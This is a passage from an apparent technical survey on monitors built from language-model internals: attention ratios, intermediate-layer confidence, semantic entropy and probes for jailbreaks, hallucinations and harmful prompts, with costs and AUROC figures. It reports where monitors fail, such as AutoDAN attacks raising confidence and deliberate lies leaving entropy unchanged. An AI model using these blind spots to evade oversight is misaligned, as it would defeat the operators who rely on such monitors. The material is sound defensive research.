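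| Detector | Training task | Marked passages, same task | Marked passages, other task | Windows, same task | Windows, other task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookback Lens | Questions | 0.912 | 0.853 | 0.871 | 0.661 |
| Probe on layer 28 | Questions | 0.914 | 0.836 | 0.973 | 0.577 |
| Lookback Lens | Summaries | 0.888 | 0.820 | 0.853 | 0.660 |
| Probe on layer 28 | Summaries | 0.833 | 0.847 | 0.952 | 0.588 |

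The probe and Lookback Lens did about equally well on marked passages. On windows, the probe was clearly better at the task it had been trained on, and Lookback Lens was better at the other task, though its score of 0.66 is still weak. A text classifier trained on about 731,000 examples scored 0.571 on windows from summaries and 0.618 on windows from answers.

For some heads, a falling ratio, meaning more attention to the model's own text, was associated with more accurate answers, perhaps because those heads keep the answer consistent. Using only the ten most important heads also made detection much worse. A detector trained on questions and tested on summaries scored 0.712 with those ten, compared with 0.853 with all the heads.

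The detector can also help prevent errors. When the model wrote eight possible continuations at a time and Lookback Lens picked the best, the share of correct summaries rose from 49.0% to 58.6% on a new collection of articles. Writing eight versions takes much more computation than monitoring one.

### Moving to another model

Attention heads in the same position can have different functions in different models, so these detectors, like probes, are hard to move between models. Chuang and colleagues transferred Lookback Lens from the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 to the 13-billion-parameter version by fitting a conversion between the two models' heads. On marked passages, the transferred detectors had an AUROC of 0.735 to 0.806, compared with 0.840 to 0.933 for detectors trained on the larger model.

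*LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva et al., 2026) tested a harder case, in which the detector had never been fitted to the model it monitored. Lookback ratios gave an average AUROC of 0.515, barely better than guessing. The paper's own detector, a neural network whose output doesn't depend on how a model orders its heads, reached 0.694 with next-token probabilities as an additional input and 0.656 without them. Attention patterns therefore seem to have something in common across models, but not enough yet for a dependable monitor.

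Other detectors treat the attention table as a network of connected tokens and measure the network's shape. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) cites one with an AUROC of 0.889 on trivia questions. *Spectral Guardrails for Agents in the Wild* (2026) uses the same idea to detect faulty tool calls by agents. One version caught 156 of 200 faulty calls, but only 40% of its flags were correct, so it also raised about 234 false alarms.

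### What it costs to get the weights

Fast attention software doesn't keep the attention weights that the focus score uses, although Hung and colleagues describe the score as needing no extra computation because the model computes attention anyway. For a prompt of 100,000 tokens, one head's full table of weights has 10 billion entries and would take 20 gigabytes at two bytes each. A model with 1,024 heads would need about 20 terabytes.

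Researchers often work around this by switching to slower software that keeps the attention tables. In Kawasaki and Lee's tests, this raised peak memory from 1.7 to 9.6 gigabytes at only 2,048 tokens, whereas the activation probe needed 2.2 gigabytes. Most of the extra memory was unnecessary, because Attention Tracker uses only the last token's row, which takes 200 kilobytes per head for 100,000 tokens.

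Serving software still has to be changed to return that row. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM plug-in for vLLM, a popular program for running open models that does not normally expose attention. The plug-in saves the queries and keys of selected heads and recalculates their attention weights afterwards. If each query has 128 numbers, one row for a 100,000-token prompt takes about 26 million operations. IBM's example for an 8-billion-parameter model uses 41 heads, so it needs about 1 billion operations for the whole prompt, compared with about 16 billion per token for the model itself.

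Lookback Lens is more demanding because it needs a row of attention weights from every head for each new token. For an 8-billion-parameter model with 1,024 heads processing 100,000 tokens of text, recalculating these rows would take about 26 billion operations per token, more than the model's basic forward pass. Custom attention code could avoid the recalculation by summing the weights on the source and on the answer as it runs, and returning only two numbers per head.

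On a 13-billion-parameter model, LEMON added 6% to 8% to the time per token. In the faster version, the detector took only 0.3 of the 2.6 extra milliseconds, and extracting and preparing the attention weights took the rest. The researchers timed this on a single example, and the overhead could be larger on long texts.

### Why attention says little about harm

These detectors need a prompt with parts that play different roles, such as an instruction and a document. The software that assembles the prompt usually knows where each part begins and ends, so it can add up the attention weight on each part. A plain request for help with a weapon has no such division, and a model that follows the request has its attention where it should be. The weights also show only where a head gets its information, and the information itself is in the values, so a head could have much the same pattern on a bread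 recipe as on instructions for making a nerve agent.

Bar-Shalom and colleagues tried to predict which jailbreaks would succeed from how little the last token attended to the system's instructions. The average AUROC was 0.585, and LEMON raised it only to 0.650.

Attention patterns are even less promising for detecting lies. Hung, Chuang, Bar-Shalom and their colleagues tested injections, unsupported answers and jailbreaks, but not deliberate deception. A model that misreports a document on purpose may have to attend closely to it to select what to change, so its lookback ratios could look the same as those of an honest summary. The ratios could also look the same if a model faithfully repeats a false source.

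## Confidence at intermediate layers and early decisions

A monitor that uses attention needs a prompt with distinct parts, such as an instruction and a document, but one that uses confidence does not, because every forward pass ends with a probability for each possible next token. Researchers first measured confidence at middle layers to save computation, and have since tried using it to detect jailbreaks and made-up answers.

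### Stopping when the next token is clear

The logit lens shows what a model would predict if it stopped at a middle layer, and an early-exit model does stop there if the prediction is clear enough. *An Efficient Inference Framework for Early-exit Large Language Models* (2024) describes a common rule in which the model stops once the probability gap between the two most likely tokens exceeds a threshold.

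Suppose a three-layer model has to continue "The capital of France is" with one of only three tokens. The table also gives the entropy of each prediction.

| After layer | Scores for "Paris", "Lyon", "the" | Probabilities | Gap between the top two | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0, 1.6, 1.0 | 0.49, 0.33, 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.02 |
| 2 | 4.0, 1.5, 0.5 | 0.90, 0.07, 0.03 | 0.83 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 6.0, 1.0, 0.0 | 0.991, 0.007, 0.002 | 0.98 | 0.06 |

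With a threshold of 0.8, the model writes "Paris" after layer 2 and skips layer 3. With a threshold of 0.9, it runs all three layers and gives the same answer.

In *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling*, Schuster, Fisch and colleagues (2022) built such a system at Google, called CALM. They trained the model to make useful predictions at every layer, which ordinary training doesn't do. On news summaries, an ideal rule that stopped at the first layer whose prediction matched the last layer's would have used an average of 1.53 of the eight layers per token, with almost no loss of quality. At its loosest setting, CALM's actual rule used 1.73 layers and made the model 3.5 times as fast.

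Measuring the gap requires a score for every token in the vocabulary at every layer, so the model sometimes ran faster while doing more computation. When writing summaries at a stricter setting, it used 5.73 layers per token and ran 1.41 times as fast, but performed more than twice as many operations per token. It still saved time because the next layer can start while the software measures the gap. With a linear probe that predicted whether stopping was safe, the model used 7.16 layers per token at the same setting and ran just as fast, with almost no extra operations.

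Early exit may also make probes trained on late layers unreliable. When a token skips those layers, CALM fills them with a copy of the last activation it computed, so a probe would receive an activation from an earlier layer than the one it was trained on.

### Catching jailbreaks before the first token

Zhao, Dou and Huang (2024) applied early decisions to safety in *EEG-Defender*. They found that the activations of jailbreak prompts resembled those of openly harmful requests in the early layers and drifted towards those of harmless prompts in the later ones. For each layer, they separately averaged the activations of harmless prompts and of harmful prompts that the model had refused. For a new prompt, the method counts how many of the first 24 of the 32 layers have an activation closer in angle to the harmful average. The model refuses if the count reaches a limit, which was 12 for Vicuna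 and 11 for Llama 2.

EEG-Defender cut the share of successful attacks from 87.3% to 8.4% on Vicuna and from 27.1% to 5.7% on Llama 2. But Vicuna also answered 20 fewer of the 300 harmless prompts, which is far too many new refusals for a large service. EEG-Defender's votes come from activations, so it is a set of simple probes and doesn't measure confidence.

*LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2025) measured it using the probability of the most likely first token of the answer. The idea was that a jailbreak splits the model's probability between answering and refusing, which should lower the probability of the top token. The table shows the AUROC on two kinds of attack, with the raw probability and with two adjustments.

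| Attack | Signal | Llama 2, 7B | Vicuna, 7B | Vicuna, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | Raw probability | 0.887 | 0.171 | 0.047 |
| AutoDAN | Adjusted | 0.958 | 0.796 | 0.937 |
| Hand-written | Raw probability | 0.924 | 0.431 | 0.551 |
| Hand-written | Adjusted | 0.964 | 0.805 | 0.949 |

On Vicuna, AutoDAN's attacks made the model more confident than harmless prompts did. This makes sense because AutoDAN searches for wording that makes a harmful answer as likely as possible. Flagging high confidence instead of low would turn an AUROC of 0.047 into 0.953, but the operator would have to know in advance whether attacks raise or lower confidence.

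One adjustment adds a sentence such as "You are a good Assistant." before every request. The other divides the scores by a number called the temperature before applying softmax. Chen and colleagues compare two prompts with three candidate tokens each. The scores 10, 9 and 1 give the top token a probability of 0.73, while 10, 8 and 8 give it 0.79. At a temperature of 2, the probabilities become 0.62 and 0.58, so the order reverses. This happens because a higher temperature gives more weight to lower-scoring tokens, and the second prompt has two with a score of 8. The extra sentence adds only a few tokens, so this monitor needs almost no extra computation. *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* (2025) extends the idea to the first few tokens of the answer.

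### How confidence changes along a prompt

In *What Intermediate Layers Know*, Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026) used the logit lens at the middle layers to calculate the entropy of the next-token prediction at each token of the prompt. Their score is the fraction of steps from one token to the next in which the entropy falls. If the entropies along a short prompt are 5.0, 4.2, 4.4, 3.1 and 2.8, it falls in three of the four steps and the score is 0.75.

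At a layer about 69% of the way through the model, this score separated harmful from ordinary prompts with an average AUROC of 0.941 on both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. On Gemma-7b, harmful prompts had more upward steps, so the researchers reversed the score's direction and got 0.759.

When the harmless prompts resembled harmful ones, the AUROC fell to about 0.35 on Llama and Qwen and 0.44 on Gemma, so the harmless prompts tended to score as more suspicious than the harmful ones. Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that the signal reflects how a prompt is built, not whether it is harmful, and they offer it as a diagnostic rather than a finished detector. They did not compare it with prompt length or a probe. At least one of their three harmful collections, AdvBench, contains plain requests, so the high scores are weak evidence that the signal would catch disguised ones.

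The benefit of using a middle layer also varies between models. With a related measure of the trend, moving from the middle layer to the last lowered the AUROC from 0.796 to 0.458 on Gemma, but only from 0.798 to 0.718 on Llama and from 0.752 to 0.743 on Qwen.

The logit lens also uses far more computation than a probe. It takes about 1 billion operations per token for each layer it reads in an 8-billion-parameter model. The researchers read eight layers, which takes about half as much computation as running an 8-billion-parameter guard classifier.

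Translating activations into words can also hide a signal. In *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* (2025), the logit lens showed different typical words for harmful and harmless prompts in an ordinary Llama model. After the model was trained to consider the user's intent, this contrast disappeared, although the activations for the two kinds of prompts were still clearly separate.

### When a model doesn't know the answer

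Confidence is more useful for detecting answers that a model is making up. If the final probabilities in the three-token example were 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, the entropy would be 1.08, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three tokens. Entropy this high often means the model doesn't know the answer. But entropy is also high when a model knows the answer and could phrase it in many ways. For example, "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital is Paris" mean the same thing but begin with different tokens.

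Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, addressed this by measuring uncertainty about meanings. The monitor asks the model the same question several times and groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a second language model checks. As *HalluScan* (2026) sets out the calculation, the share of answers in each group serves as its probability p, and

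semantic entropy = −(sum of p × log p over the groups)

Suppose a model answers ten times where a little-known painter was born. If six answers mean Lyon, three mean Paris and one means Nice, the semantic entropy is 0.90. If all ten mean Lyon, it is zero, even if the wording differs. The method targets confabulations, which are wrong answers that vary from one attempt to the next because the model produces them arbitrarily.

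Sampling several answers multiplies the computation by 5 to 10, according to *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026). A semantic entropy probe avoids this by estimating semantic entropy from the activations of a single forward pass. Researchers sample and group answers only for the training questions, then train a linear probe to predict whether the semantic entropy is high. They don't need to know which answers are correct, so training questions are easy to collect.

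In *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty* (2026), a semantic entropy probe predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.759 before the model had written anything. Two other single-pass methods scored 0.771 and 0.708. If the scores for right and wrong answers followed bell curves of equal width, a probe with an AUROC of 0.759 would catch only about 9% of wrong answers at a 1% false positive rate. It would be reasonable to use a probe like this to decide when to look up a source or sample more answers, but not when to block an answer.

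### Whether confidence can reveal a lie

Arguably, a model's confidence can show whether it knows a fact but not whether it is lying about it. A model that lies about a fact it knows isn't guessing, so it may be as confident in the false sentence as it would have been in the true one, and its probabilities should look normal.

Part of this argument applies to honest mistakes too. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) notes that entropy measures how confidently a model writes, and a model can write nonsense confidently. An honest "I don't know" has low entropy, like a correct answer. The same probably holds for a false "I don't know" from a model that is hiding something. On requests for citations, the relationship between entropy and error was reversed.

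Sampling more answers doesn't remove this weakness. *HACK* (2025) found hallucinations with low semantic entropy in Mistral models, and more of them at a sampling temperature of 0.5 than at 1. Some of that increase is expected, because a lower temperature makes the samples more alike. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) combines uncertainty about tokens with uncertainty about meanings, but its method still has difficulty identifying consistently confident hallucinations.

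*Confidently Deceptive* (2026) tests deception directly, comparing the average entropy per token under four deception conditions with a baseline on three datasets. The effect varied by model and dataset. In one model, listed as OSS, entropy rose in all twelve comparisons, by 0.002 to 0.226. In a Qwen model, one condition lowered entropy by 0.452 on one dataset and raised it by 0.125 on another.

The argument is therefore too strong if it means that deception never affects a model's confidence. Its practical conclusion still holds, because a rule such as "flag low confidence" would work for one model but fail for another, or even for the same model on a second dataset. Differences in average confidence also don't show how many individual lies a monitor would catch.

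Next-token probabilities can still help to detect lies if a monitor uses them to compare specific replies. On models with hidden goals, comparing the model's probabilities of confessing and denying worked about as well as a deception probe. Unlike entropy, which measures only how widely the probability is spread, this comparison shows which of the two replies the model favours.

### A probe that calculates more in doubtful cases

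An early-exit model spends more computation on difficult tokens, and a monitor can do the same with difficult prompts. *Beyond Linear Probes* builds a probe in stages, starting with an ordinary linear probe and adding further terms only if the score is uncertain. If x is the average activation over a prompt, the total before the sigmoid is

total = b + w·x + [sum of λ(u·x)²] + [sum of λ(u·x)³] + …

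Each bracket sums over 64 directions u, each with its own weight λ, and the full probe goes up to the fifth power. The powers let the probe multiply parts of the activation together. For instance, (x₁ + x₂)² contains the product 2x₁x₂, which is large only if both numbers are. If x₁ stood for dangerous chemicals and x₂ for a wish to hurt someone, the product would separate a poisoner's request from a chemist's better than a weighted sum could.

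Suppose the probe stops as soon as the score is below 0.1 or above 0.9. One prompt has a total of +4 after the linear term, a score of 0.98, so the probe flags it immediately. Another has a total of +0.4, a score of 0.60. The squared term lowers the total to −0.5, a score of 0.38, and the cubed term lowers it to −2.5, a score of 0.08, so the probe stops and classifies the prompt as harmless.

The researchers first trained the linear probe, then kept it fixed while they trained the squared term, and so on, so that every stopping point would be usable. They used WildGuardMix, a collection of harmful and harmless prompts with about 87,000 training examples and 1,700 test examples. They tested the probe on four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters.

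The full probe's F1 score was higher than the linear probe's on all four models, but only by 0.04 to 1.35 percentage points. On the smallest model, a simpler probe that used only products of pairs did slightly better than the full one. The full probe's gains over the linear probe were larger for some kinds of harm, with accuracy almost 10 points higher on requests for private information about individuals.

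The extra terms were more clearly useful in a test on different data. On ToxicChat, a collection of real user prompts, they reduced the share of harmless prompts wrongly flagged from 12.5% with the linear probe to 8.0% with the full probe, and raised recall from 78.7% to 82.2%. On OpenAI's moderation data, both probes wrongly flagged about 32% of harmless texts, partly because the two collections define harm differently.

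Stopping early gave nearly the same accuracy as the full probe while using few more weights than the linear probe. But there was little computation to save. On the largest Gemma model, the full probe has about 1.4 million weights and takes only about 2.8 million operations per prompt, because it reads only the average activation. Computing that average for a 1,000-token prompt takes about 5.4 million additions. Early stopping would save much more in a probe that scored every token.

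The researchers also made a preliminary comparison with language models on the same WildGuardMix test:

| Monitor | F1 score (%) |
|---|---|
| Full polynomial probe | 88.50 |
| Linear probe | 86.86 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.63 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 83.24 |
| o3-mini | 82.03 |
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion parameters | 76.85 |
| ShieldGemma, 2 billion parameters | 69.90 |

A linear probe can be very competitive when its operator has plenty of labelled examples that match the intended use, but this result does not establish that probes are generally better than Llama Guard 3. The probes were trained on WildGuardMix's own training examples, so they were fitted to its labels for harmful content. The language models had no such training, and the researchers did little to optimise their instructions. In Llorente-Saguer's comparison, where the probes were trained on only 200 prompts, Llama Guard 3 had the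 higher recall.

### Monitoring with the drafting layer

Speculative decoding speeds up text generation by having a small model draft several tokens, which the large model checks in one forward pass. Checking five tokens takes little longer than generating one, because reading the large model's parameters from memory takes most of the time. Some recent models, including Qwen3.5, have a built-in drafter, a single extra layer that predicts the tokens that follow from the large model's final activations.

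*Speculative Probing* (Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov, August 2026) turns this drafting layer into a monitor. Instead of the next token, the layer receives a vector trained for the monitoring task. This vector acts like the question in Anthropic's suffix probe, but only one layer has to process it. The layer can attend to every earlier token, using results it has already stored for drafting, and a linear classifier turns its output into a score. In speculative decoding the large model checks the drafted tokens, but it doesn't check this score.

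On Qwen3.5-9B, the simplest version trains only about 8,200 numbers. Longer versions run the layer two or five times, with a new trained list each time. The researchers tested the method on four tasks, including detecting reasoning that repeats itself, which could help an operator decide when to stop it. The table shows accuracy on the safety task, which involves judging prompts in several languages.

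| Monitored model | Small neural network on the last token | MultiMax | Drafting layer, one run | Drafting layer, five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 73.3% | 80.5% | 74.5% | 76.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 74.1% | 80.5% | 76.2% | 77.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 75.0% | 77.8% | 76.2% | 78.2% |
| MiniCPM4.1-8B | 65.2% | 67.0% | 65.8% | 64.5% |

On the same prompts, GPT-5.4-mini scored 78.1%, Qwen3Guard 74.5% and Llama Guard 3 67.3%. Zhang and colleagues write that their probes match or beat the two guard classifiers, which is true for the Qwen models but not for MiniCPM, whose developers added the drafting layer after the main training. The guards were again at a disadvantage, because only the probes had trained on this collection. With 500 test prompts, each figure is uncertain by about 4 points either way. Half the prompts were harmful, so 78% accuracy means that the miss rate and the false positive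 rate average 22%, and none of these monitors could safely block requests without a second check.

The drafting layer's clearest advantage came on unfamiliar data. When the researchers applied the Qwen3.5-9B monitors to WildGuardMix without retraining, MultiMax fell from 80.5% to 69.0%, while the two-run version of the drafting layer scored 79.0%. The result comes from only one pair of datasets, but for a monitor in use, this advantage matters more than a small lead on familiar prompts.

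Zhang and colleagues estimate that each additional monitor sharing the drafting layer's stored results adds less than 1% to the computation, but they did not measure the delay in milliseconds. By a rough count, one run of the drafting layer on Qwen3.5-9B takes half a billion operations, about 3% of what the model needs to generate one token. That is negligible for one check per exchange, but not for a check at every token.

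MultiMax takes about 0.8 million operations per prompt token, so it needs less computation than the drafting layer on prompts shorter than about 600 tokens. Most prompts in the safety test had fewer than 50 tokens. On a 100,000-token prompt, the drafting layer would need about 2 billion operations and MultiMax about 80 billion.

*SafeSpec* (2026) stays closer to the original draft-and-check procedure. It adds a small safety classifier to the large model, and the classifier scores the drafted tokens in the same forward pass that checks them. Such a system could discard an unsafe draft before the user sees any of it.
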